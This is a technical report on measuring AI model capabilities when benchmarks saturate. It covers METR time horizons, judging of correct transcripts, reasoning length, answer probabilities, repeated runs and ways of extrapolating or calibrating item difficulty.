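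Models still fail plenty of work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees. This is good evidence that upper bounds still exist for some kinds of work. It doesn't carry over to other kinds, because a model that writes poor research plans might still be very good at breaking into computer systems. Human experts also have to grade this work, which makes large samples expensive.

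Evaluators can also bound capability by extrapolating a trend. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model fitted the historical growth in time horizons, projected that growth six months ahead, and asked whether the projected capabilities would be enough to pose the dangers it was considering. This method requires a reliable measurement of the current model to show that it is still on the trend, but not a task that the model fails. The method is least dependable when capability jumps suddenly, and such a jump could go unnoticed once the newest models are too capable for the test suite to measure reliably.

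A more direct approach is to let outsiders study what a model does inside the company that built it. METR took this approach in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such an assessment can cover real work that no benchmark contains, but the public has to trust the assessor's interpretation of evidence it can't see.

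None of these methods can produce a reassuring upper bound if the model has the capability. A missing bound may mean that the test is too easy, or that the danger it was meant to rule out is present. An evaluator who can't tell which should write "we could not rule this out", because a developer who reads only "at least 16 hours" may take 16 hours as the model's actual limit.

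## Measuring differences on items that every strong model solves

Two models that solve every item in a bank get the same score, but one may reach its answers more directly, or succeed on every attempt while the other fails one attempt in ten. An evaluator with no harder items can look for evidence of ability in these differences.

### Predicting ability from correct solutions

The October 2026 study *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether correct solutions alone reveal how strong a model is. It recreates the problem with past models, grouped by half-year of release. About eight models from one half-year serve as references with known abilities, and eight from the next are the targets.

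An item counts as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it on their first attempt. For each subject, the prediction methods use only transcripts of correct solutions to up to 100 saturated items. A transcript records a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools. The study holds out the harder items and uses them to measure each target's actual ability. The main results cover science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity for 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026.

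| Method | Mean squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: mean ability of the reference models | 1.37 | 0.88–1.87 |
| Simple features, such as length, hedging words and tool calls | 0.86 | 0.52–1.21 |
| Embeddings, which turn each transcript into a list of numbers | 1.01 | 0.61–1.41 |
| Absolute scoring: a judge model rates one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | 0.67–1.35 |
| Pairwise judging: a judge model compares two transcripts | 0.26 | 0.18–0.34 |

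Pairwise judging had an error about 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. It typically missed by about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. The other three methods also had lower average errors than the baseline, but none was significantly better on a test that penalizes overconfident predictions.

In pairwise judging, another language model reads two correct solutions to the same item and picks the one from the more capable model. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. If it prefers the target in w of n comparisons with a reference, the study computes

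ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Comparisons between reference models show how quickly this number grows with the difference in ability. That growth rate is the judge's sensitivity, and dividing the number by it gives the target's distance from the reference. With a sensitivity of 1.5, for example, winning 60 of 80 comparisons puts the target 0.71 units above the reference. The study averages these estimates and includes a normal prior centered on the references' mean ability.

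This method also has a ceiling. Before the prior is applied, winning all 80 comparisons would put the target 2.9 units above the reference, and winning 20 out of 20 would put it 2.0 units above. When the target wins every comparison, the result depends on the correction and the number of comparisons, as it does with a perfect test score.

The 5.3-fold improvement also looks large partly because the baseline is weak: it gives every new model the mean ability of the older ones. This is complete shrinkage, since it ignores all evidence about the new model. An evaluator testing a new frontier model would more naturally guess that it is about as strong as the best reference model. A rough calculation from the overall abilities listed in the study suggests that this guess would have cut the squared error about 3.5-fold without anyone reading a transcript. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable,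 because those abilities come from all the items. Judging can also rank the new models against each other, which this guess can't do.

### Which parts of the transcript matter

The study hid parts of the transcripts to see which ones pairwise judging needed. Hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The increase in mathematics, from 0.31 to 0.51, could be due to chance. Hiding tool use raised the error to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding, and hiding the models' messages had no significant effect in any domain.

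The position of the text mattered less. In coding and mathematics, the judge could do without any single third of the transcript, but in cybersecurity the last third mattered most.

Reasoning is important, but developers of closed models usually hide it. The study therefore tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding with every model's reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six.

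In one example, gpt-oss-20b and the stronger GLM-5.2 both correctly found the energy levels of a simple quantum system. gpt-oss-20b recalled the key fact as a standard result, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 because of the derivation, whichever answer came first, but overlooked a mistake in it. The judge picked the stronger model here, but a still stronger model might skip the derivation because the fact is so familiar.

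### Where the predictions failed

The study also tested the methods on earlier periods in mathematics and science. In four of these ten tests, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline:

| Subject and target period | Baseline error | Pairwise error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Science, late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics, early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

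The two ties probably come from judges that could not tell the reference models apart, because the method falls back on the baseline when it has no usable comparisons.

The early 2025 failure matters most for a test of new models because that period brought the study's first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Judges from late 2024 placed the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low in mathematics. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the three ordinary ones. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error to 3.37, but with only five models this could be due to chance. The method based on simple features did far worse, with an error of 578 across all eight models, probably because it extrapolated from much shorter transcripts.

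The study found no sign that pairwise judging gets worse as targets rise further above the strongest reference model, but none of the 16 main targets was more than about 0.9 units above that model by the listed abilities. In early 2025, the strongest mathematics target was about 1.5 units above it. The larger gap and the new style of reasoning appeared together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the failure.

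Old reference models also made the predictions worse. For science targets from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. Removing the strongest references raised the error much more than removing the weakest.

The main test is also easier than evaluating models with a fully saturated bank, because weaker models could still fail some of the saturated items. When the study kept only items that all the reference and target models solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's error. On those items, the ratio was 0.19 in coding, 0.40 in cybersecurity, 0.81 in mathematics and 1.18 in science, though the science estimate was very uncertain. The method therefore looks useful for long tasks with many steps, but much less so for short questions. It costs $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, so cost is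 unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Adding the length of the reasoning

Psychologists have long combined people's answers with their response times. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for language models, using the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning before the final answer in place of response time. Each model gets an ability and a "speed", where a low speed means long reasoning. The software estimates the correlation between the two, ρ, from the calibration models.

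Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models on four sets of mathematics problems. On every set, models with higher ability wrote longer reasoning. Taking the length of the reasoning into account reduced the average error in predicting answers to unseen questions from 0.269 to 0.183. It also changed some rankings. On one set, a model with 14 correct answers and longer reasoning ranked above one with 15 correct answers.

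Length still varies when every answer is correct, so it can separate models with perfect records. But it does so only through the correlation. Xu and colleagues show that the precision of the ability estimate is

1 / (1 − ρ²) + the test information

With ρ = −0.8, the first term is 2.8 instead of the usual 1, so the largest standard error the software can report falls from 1 to 0.6.

The running example shows what this does to a strong model. Suppose a model solves all ten items of difficulty 2, ρ is −0.8 and the lengths reveal its speed exactly. Keeping the logistic curve used so far (Xu and colleagues use a similar one), the MAP estimates are:

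| Reasoning length compared with the calibration average | Ability estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation shorter | 1.47 |
| Average | 1.89 |
| 1 standard deviation longer | 2.32 |
| 2 standard deviations longer | 2.75 |
| 3 standard deviations longer | 3.22 |

The estimate without length is 2.90. Adding length therefore lowers the score unless the reasoning is at least 2.3 standard deviations longer than average.

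That would be a serious error if stronger models reason more briefly, and some do. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the most accurate of four small models used 3,573 tokens per answer and the least accurate used 8,723. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 was the most accurate and most efficient of the models it tested. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the best reasoning length falls as models become more capable.

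Response length also reflects failure as well as effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote 86% more tokens when its answer was wrong. Comparing lengths only on problems that every model solved avoids this. *Ring-Zero* (2026) makes this comparison on competition problems and finds that its new model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as the other four. The shorter responses could be a sign of greater ability, but the Latency-Response model would treat them as evidence of lower ability.

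Xu and colleagues did not test their method on models stronger than every model in the calibration set. In the prediction test, they calibrated on 100 of 128 model entries, chosen at random, and tested on the other 28. No model had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Adding the probability of the correct answer

Some software reports the probability a model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use the probability of the correct option as a fractional score. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.97 scores 0.97 instead of 1. This score serves as an estimate of the chance of success in the two-parameter model, which can combine it with right-or-wrong answers from other AI models.

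Fractional scores avoid the infinite estimate, because a model rarely assigns a probability of exactly 1. In the running example, an average probability of 0.97 gives an ability of 5.48, and 0.99 gives 6.60. Subtracting 0.3 or 0.1 of a point from a perfect score gives the same estimates, but here the model's probabilities determine the size of the subtraction.

But a model can answer every item correctly without being fully confident. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct option on every item and always picks the most likely option, it gets every item right, but its fractional score gives an ability of only 2.4. Takayama and Shimizu found a similar discrepancy in real data from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. For 22 models with both kinds of data, ability estimates tended to be higher from right-or-wrong answers than from probabilities. A gap between two strong models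 could therefore reflect how sharply their developers tuned the probabilities.

Takayama and Shimizu also did not test the method on models stronger than the calibration models. Their simulations drew all abilities from a single normal distribution, and their real data included older models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In the simulations, probabilities gave more accurate estimates than right-or-wrong answers, but this was partly because the design made the probabilities less noisy.

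Many newer models can't be scored this way. Some developers don't release the probabilities, and a reasoning model writes a long text before choosing an option, so the probability of its answer is not directly available. Confidence in the tokens of the reasoning is a poor substitute, at least in the small model studied in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026). Across 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, a popular confidence score mostly measured length and did not predict correctness once length was taken into account.

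An evaluator can also ask the model how sure it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) checks whether stated confidence is higher for successes than for failures. The evaluator can't make this check when a model solves every item, because there are no failures to compare.

Transcript judging, reasoning length and answer probabilities therefore all rely on an estimate of how the signal relates to ability, which evaluators make using models weaker than the one they want to measure. If that relationship is different for the new model, evaluators can't tell from its perfect record, because it has no failures that could contradict the estimate.

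An evaluator can partly check the method by calibrating it on the weaker reference models and predicting the results of the strongest ones. A random split is too easy because it puts strong models in both the calibration set and the test set. Even a method that passes has only been tested up to the strongest reference model. Its prediction can help an evaluator decide which model to study further, but shouldn't replace the lower bound in a published result.

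### Repeating the easy items

Success over repeated runs is easier to interpret, because an evaluator can report it without converting it to ability. In the running example, if each of the ten items were run 20 times, a model at ability 4 would fail about 24 times, one at 6 about 3.6 times and one at 8 about 0.5 times. Repeated runs can therefore provide information about a model that solved every item the first time. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but METR's runs were not.

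*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of them at least once but only 17.6% every time. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% every time, the highest rate. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success in a single run but second on success in all 20.

Rabanser and colleagues define the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 whether the model always solves it or always fails it, so the share of items solved in every run is a more useful measure on easy items. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

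Rewording a question is a stricter test than repeating it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, rewrote benchmark questions without changing their meaning. Four models had accuracies within 2.8 percentage points of each other on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but the share of problems they solved under every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. In a separate experiment, models were less likely to succeed on all five attempts when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. The difference was significant in 11 of 12 settings.

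Wrong answer keys can hide these failures, because people may dismiss a model's last few errors as faults in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned questions from 15 benchmarks and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school mathematics problems.

Reliability on easy items is still a poor substitute for ability on hard ones. Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-Mini with the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on tasks that require calling software tools. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 percentage points more likely to succeed under all five wordings, but 6.8 points less likely to succeed under at least one. A single ability score based on either result would hide the other, so an evaluator should report both rates instead.

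## Extrapolating difficulty beyond the calibrated range

When a bank runs out of hard items, an evaluator has to add harder ones, but the adaptive software can't use an item until it has a difficulty estimate. Ordinary calibration can't estimate an item's difficulty if every available model fails it. The evaluator can instead predict the difficulty, for example from how long the task takes people or from the question's wording. These predictions build on the items already in the bank, so the evaluator first needs to know whether those items' difficulties still hold for a new model.

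### Do old difficulties hold for new models?

Li and colleagues ran two tests on ARC, the set of science questions. In one, they calibrated the items without the 321 models in the Mixtral family, which has an unusual architecture, and then scored those models. In the other, the release-date test described earlier, they scored models newer than the calibration models. The table shows the average difference between a model's adaptive score and its score on the whole bank.

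| Target standard error | Random split | Mixtral family left out | Later releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

Leaving out a whole model family made little difference to the errors. The errors for later models were 31% to 50% larger than in the random split, but still small on a scale where abilities run from about −3 to 3.

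These figures can miss the error that matters most here, which is an error in the calibrated difficulties themselves. The adaptive score and the whole-bank score both depend on those difficulties, so if they were all one unit too high for the new models, both scores would be one unit too high and the difference between them would stay the same. Predicted accuracy is a better check because Li and colleagues could compare it with each model's actual marks. Its average error rose from 3.2–3.4 percentage points to 4.4–4.5 in both tests.

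In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) describe a similar check on a benchmark of 820 problems that each require several kinds of reasoning. They refitted the bank 47 times, each time leaving out one configuration (a model at one setting of its thinking budget), and then scored that configuration. No configuration's estimated ability moved by more than 0.063 logits, and the median shift was 0.024.

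Each refit left out one of the 47 configurations but often kept the same model at another setting. GPT-5.4 Pro, near the top of the leaderboard, gained only 0.012 logits between its two highest settings, so leaving out either one still left an almost equally strong configuration in the calibration set.

A model that is newer than the calibration models, or simply not among them, isn't necessarily stronger than all of them. If it falls within their range, both weaker and stronger models have answered the same items, so the fitted curves only have to interpolate. For a model above the range, the curves have to extrapolate, because no stronger model has answered any of the items. Average results over 322 later models can also look good even if the predictions for the few strongest are badly wrong. A stricter test of the method would hold out all the strongest models together, calibrate on the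 rest, and compare the held-out models' predicted and actual success rates on the hardest items.

The items that are hard for a new model may differ from those that were hard for the calibration models. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the usual formulas predict that a more able model will do better on every item. LSIRM relaxes this by giving each model and each item a position on a map, so that a model's chance of success also depends on its distance from the item. A model trained in a new way might land where no calibration model has been, and a single difficulty value might then not describe an item well for both old and new models.

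Some published banks already include extrapolated difficulties. In GIM, the strongest configuration has an ability of about 1.63, but the fitted difficulties run up to 14.9. The judges give partial credit, so the software can fit a straight line to the log-odds of the score and extend it to the point where the score would reach 50%.

Suppose the average score on a problem rises from 10% for the weakest configuration to 15% for the strongest, which is three logits higher in ability. Without the penalties used in the real fit, the fitted line reaches 50% at an ability of 12.9, which is the problem's estimated difficulty. If the strongest configuration had scored 16% instead, the estimate would be 10.9, two logits lower. We can therefore conclude from these data that the problem is very hard, but we can't estimate its difficulty precisely.

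### Human working time

*BRIDGE* links human time to difficulty with a regression. It fits the two-parameter model to AI models' results on several benchmarks and then draws a line through METR's 170 timed tasks:

ln(human time) = 0.815 × difficulty + constant

Each extra unit of difficulty goes with 2.26 times as much human time, and the line explains 81% of the variance in log time.

The equation predicts time from difficulty, but an evaluator with a new task needs to predict difficulty from time. Simply reversing the equation exaggerates the differences in difficulty because it ignores the scatter around the line. The correct slope is 0.81/0.815, or about 0.99 units of difficulty for each unit of log time. A task that takes people eight times as long as another is about 2.1 units harder, whereas the reversed equation would give 2.6.

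METR's tasks range from about a second to many hours, which makes a figure as high as 81% easier to reach. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with a narrower range, the predicted times explained 45% of the variance, though 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the time the first human solver took. The check left out the tasks for which an evaluator most needs a prediction, those that every model failed, because their fitted difficulties were unreliable.

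The link between time and difficulty also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) found time horizons for visual computer tasks 40 to 100 times shorter than for its software and research tasks. A five-minute visual task would therefore be about as hard for a model as a software task of three to eight hours. An evaluator who used the software regression would underestimate the visual task's difficulty by about four units.

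Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty within METR's suite. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives each task a difficulty that rises with log human time, plus a random amount. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% time horizon is 21 minutes if every task has the typical difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. The second figure is lower because Claude fails too many of the unusually hard short tasks. Part of the variation in difficulty comes from errors in the human times, so the true gap between the two horizons is probably smaller.

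### Why the longest tasks tend to be overrated

Barry measured those errors in an analysis for METR. About 80% of single human attempts took a time within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. About 80% of these estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, which is about 1.4 units of difficulty by the regression above.

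Barry could check the estimates only on tasks that someone had also completed. Most of the longest tasks have no human times, and the estimates for those could be worse. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor complains that METR's data list the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Random errors like these make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If we sort tasks by estimated length, the top of the list contains some tasks that really are long and others that somebody overestimated. Underestimated tasks drop further down.

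Suppose true task lengths are centred on one hour, with about two thirds within a factor of 4.5 of that, and the estimates have the noise Barry measured. A task estimated at 24 hours then has a likely true length of only 8.4 hours. If three people had completed it in an average of 24 hours, the likely length would be about 18 hours.

An adaptive test amplifies errors in difficulty ratings. For a strong model, the software picks the items with the highest difficulty ratings, which are the most likely to be overrated. If the model solves them, its ability estimate comes out too high. Averaging over many items doesn't remove the error, because the software selected all of them for their high ratings.

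Other errors have the opposite effect. METR leaves out failed human attempts, many of which fail for irrelevant reasons. If it counted a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, its task lengths would rise. Timing faster engineers would lower them. METR thinks that such conventions could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

In the simpler of two tests of how much the noise matters, Barry lowered every task length above eight hours to eight. This cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10–15%, but some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain the whole result.

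The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the time horizon changes, and extends that trend back to zero noise. Barry created 200 noisy datasets for each level of added noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the standard estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Three other curves gave estimates between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

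SIMEX is itself an extrapolation, and Barry is cautious about it. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised the estimate for Opus 4.6 by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Barry couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for leading models.

Language models can also estimate how long a task would take a person, which is much cheaper than timing people. BRIDGE tested such estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, their estimates were bunched together and separated the longer tasks poorly. Such estimates may help an evaluator decide which of two new tasks to try first, but they are a poor basis for placing either task on the ability scale.

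### Predicting difficulty from the text

Sometimes an evaluator has only the item itself. Test developers usually hide new questions, unscored, in real tests to collect answers, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) explains. Predicting difficulty from the text avoids this step. Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT*, trace the idea to a 1973 model that uses a linear regression:

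b = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the item, such as how rare its words are, and the software learns the weights w from answers to existing items. Newer versions often use embeddings of the text as features. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) trains a neural network to produce the features, and describes items with no recorded answers as a particularly hard case.

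Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, trained a difficulty predictor on the answers of 172 language models to questions from 22 datasets. They report that the predicted difficulties worked about as well as those from ordinary calibration, at much lower cost.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) tests predictions for programming tasks from four benchmarks. It compares embeddings with 15 features that a language model rated for each task. Both beat the baseline on tasks left out of the training data, and combining them improved the predictions slightly.

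AUC measures the predictor's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. If every model failed a task, raising its predicted difficulty from 5 to 50 would not lower the AUC. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that the highest predicted difficulties are accurate.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that a task's fitted difficulty can also reflect how feasible the task is, how strictly it is graded, and how familiar it is to the models. A predictor trained on such difficulties may therefore predict high difficulty for a task whose hidden tests reject correct work.

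Regression also underrates the hardest items. If the features explain half the variance in difficulty, items that are truly three standard deviations above the mean are predicted, on average, to be only about 1.5 standard deviations above it. By contrast, an evaluator who takes raw estimates of human time at face value overrates the longest tasks.

The text of some questions barely shows how difficult they are. One GIM problem presents a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code on its letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting described in the letter. The United States introduced ZIP codes in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. The question is short and needs no long calculation, so a predictor might well rate it as easy.

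Above the calibrated range, the prediction depends heavily on the type of statistical model used. AutoIRT, which Sharpnack and colleagues built for Duolingo's English test, predicts answers from a person's ability and an item's features, then finds the item curve closest to those predictions. It uses decision trees, whose output stops changing once an input passes the highest value in the training data, so its predictions level off for anyone stronger than the strongest test taker in that data. A linear regression's predictions would keep rising, but there are no answers from this range to support either behavior.

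Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. Its reward depends only on how close a question's predicted difficulty is to the requested one, not on how models perform on the question. If an evaluator requests a difficulty above the calibrated range, this model may learn to write text that merely resembles hard questions.

### Puzzles with an adjustable size

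Software can generate some puzzles, such as mazes and chains of sums, at any size. The evaluator knows each puzzle's size exactly and doesn't need to time humans solving it, but still has to find out how difficulty grows with size.

A simple approach treats the puzzle as n steps that must all succeed. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent, then

P(success) = qⁿ

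The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses this formula to suggest why METR's longer tasks might separate models more sharply than its one-step tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of solving a 69-step puzzle, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of solving a 693-step puzzle. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets a model solve puzzles about ten times longer with the same chance of success, so difficulty rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

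This rule can fail outside the range of puzzle sizes used to derive it. A model that writes a short program to solve the puzzle may solve a thousand-step puzzle as easily as a fifty-step one. A model that reaches its output limit will fail every puzzle above a certain size. Results from weaker models that worked through smaller puzzles step by step would not predict either outcome.

A puzzle can also be made harder without making it larger. GIM includes a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle with added weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. It is barely longer than the original, but remembering the standard answer doesn't help.

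### Two curves that agree inside the range

Suppose a model solves half of all 100-step puzzles. The table compares the formula for independent steps with a logistic curve that has the same height and slope at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent steps | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 96% |
| 25 | 84% | 87% |
| 50 | 71% | 72% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 28% |
| 400 | 6% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

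Up to 200 steps, the curves differ by at most about three percentage points, so telling them apart would take many answers. At 1,000 steps, they differ by a factor of 40.

Suppose a new model solves 4% of the 1,000-step puzzles. According to the logistic curve, it is no better than the old model, but by the formula for independent steps, it would have an even chance of solving puzzles of about 215 steps, more than twice the old model's 100.

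The same problem arises with real data. Barry fitted various curves to METR's results. Several predicted left-out tasks about equally well, but reasonable choices of curve gave 50% time horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

### Equal steps on the scale

Equal steps on the scale aren't necessarily equal steps in capability, even if the item curves predict every answer correctly. As Choi noted, one can stretch or squeeze the scale and adjust the curves to match, without changing the predictions. On the logistic scale, improving from 27% to 50% on an item counts as the same gain as improving from 50% to 73%, but the answers don't show that these are equal gains in capability.

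The essay on the y-axis compares METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes). Measured in minutes, the improvement from one to the other is larger than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is the same size as an improvement from 10 minutes to about 25. Similarly, on school tests that span many grades, children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the scaling method.

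Harder items can also change the apparent rate of progress. The essay notes that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones in Epoch AI's capability index. It suggests that this might explain some of the apparent acceleration in AI progress that year, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

The choice of curve matters less for the overall pattern of results. Epoch's index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so charts of the two look much the same. For models above the calibrated range, an evaluator can often defend the claim that one is stronger than another, but needs a good reason to trust the spacing of the scale before claiming that a model improved twice as much as its predecessor did.

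### Predicting ability from training compute

*Item Response Scaling Laws* predicts the ability of a model from the amount of computation used to train it:

θ = k × ln(C) + m

Here C is the training compute, and k and m come from smaller models of the same kind. Each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by about 2.3 times k.

In the main test, the researchers tried to predict from smaller models which mixtures of training data would produce the highest-scoring models at 1 billion parameters. They used 6,612 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, an existing collection that covers 25 mixtures. They calibrated 37,682 multiple-choice questions on models from five mixtures, then estimated the abilities of models from the other 20 with 50 questions per benchmark.

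The method matched the best traditional approach on three of the ten benchmarks and beat the alternatives on four. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions were too similar in difficulty to separate the models well.

In another test, the researchers estimated ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict how scores on the harder half would rise with compute. The predictions were close, which is encouraging for extrapolating from easy items to hard ones. But the researchers had already calibrated the harder questions. The calibration mixtures also seem to have included models as large as those whose scores were predicted, so this wasn't a test on models stronger than every calibration model.

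In a smaller test, 12 language models repeatedly attempted 120 questions, and the researchers first removed questions that the models almost never solved. The method needs known item difficulties to predict a score, so it can't supply difficulties for new hard items. The researchers also warn that difficulties from one test setup may not hold in another.

Scaling laws are more useful for planning an item bank. If the strongest calibration model has an ability of 2 and the scaling law predicts 4 for the next one, an evaluator can start writing harder items before that model is ready. If the forecast is wrong, some of the new items will be too easy or too hard. That wastes money, but it doesn't bias the new model's score as long as the forecast isn't used in scoring.

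## Calibrating new items that no existing model can solve

Developers of human tests regularly calibrate new items on people who are taking the real test. This works because some people solve each new item and others fail it. An evaluator who writes items for a future AI model may find that every current model fails them. The failures set a minimum for an item's difficulty, but they don't show how far above that minimum the item lies or whether anyone could solve it.

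### How human tests calibrate new items

Online calibration means hiding new, unscored items in a real adaptive test. Examinees can't tell which items are new, so they should try equally hard on all of them. In the Swedish driving test, 5 of the 70 items are for calibration (Bjermo, Fackle-Fornius and Miller, *Optimizing calibration designs with uncertainty in abilities*, 2025). *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* (Sun and Ye, 2019) describes a design in which 2,000 examinees each answer six of 30 new items, which gives 400 answers per item.

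The software estimates each examinee's ability from the calibrated items, then fits a curve for each new item to the examinees' answers to it. The abilities are on the bank's scale, so the new difficulties are too.

*Scale Drift In On-Line Calibration* (Stocking, 1988) develops two early methods of online calibration for an adaptive test used by the American armed forces. Method A treats every ability estimate as exact. Method B also gives examinees some anchor items with known difficulties. It recalibrates the anchor items by Method A, compares the results with the known values, and uses the difference to correct the calibration of the new items.

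Two later methods use the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm, which replaces each ability estimate with a distribution. The one-cycle version has two steps:

1. Compute each examinee's posterior distribution of ability from the calibrated items.
2. Find the difficulty and discrimination that make the answers to the new item most probable, averaged over those distributions.

The multiple-cycle version then also uses the answers to the new items as evidence about ability, and repeats both steps until the new items' parameters stop changing. The old items' parameters stay fixed throughout.

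*A Comparative Study of Online Pretest Item Calibration/Scaling Methods in CAT* (Ban, Hanson and colleagues, 2000) compared these four methods and a fifth in simulations with 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examinees. Each simulated examinee took 30 items chosen adaptively from a bank of 520 mathematics items, plus ten new ones. The multiple-cycle method had the smallest errors at every sample size, and Method A had the largest errors overall. Method B also did well, but its anchor items make the test longer.

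The multiple-cycle method uses the new items to estimate ability. Ban and colleagues warn that a few bad items can therefore distort the calibration of the rest, especially if each examinee has answered only ten or so calibrated items.

These methods also assume that only a small number of new items are being added to a well-calibrated bank, as *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* points out. An evaluator who has to replace all of a bank's hard items at once doesn't meet that condition.

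### Why calibration needs examinees near the item's difficulty

An examinee who is almost certain to fail an item provides little information about it. *Optimal Item Calibration for Computerized Achievement Tests* (Ul Hassan and Miller, 2019) shows that if abilities are known, each answer gives as much information about the item's difficulty as about the examinee's ability. The table applies this to an item with a known discrimination of 1 and no guessing.

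| Examinees' ability | Chance of success | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the item's difficulty | 50% | 100 |
| 1 logit below | 27% | about 130 |
| 2 logits below | 12% | about 240 |
| 3 logits below | 5% | about 550 |
| 4 logits below | 2% | about 1,400 |
| 5 logits below | 0.7% | about 3,800 |

Estimating discrimination requires a different sample from estimating difficulty. The information about discrimination is (θ − b)² · P · (1 − P), which is zero for an examinee at the item's difficulty. To estimate both parameters well, a test developer needs one group of examinees below the item's difficulty and another above it, but there is no upper group for an item that no model can solve. With a discrimination of 1, the best positions for the two groups are about 1.5 logits on either side of the item's difficulty, where 18% and 82% of examinees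 succeed.

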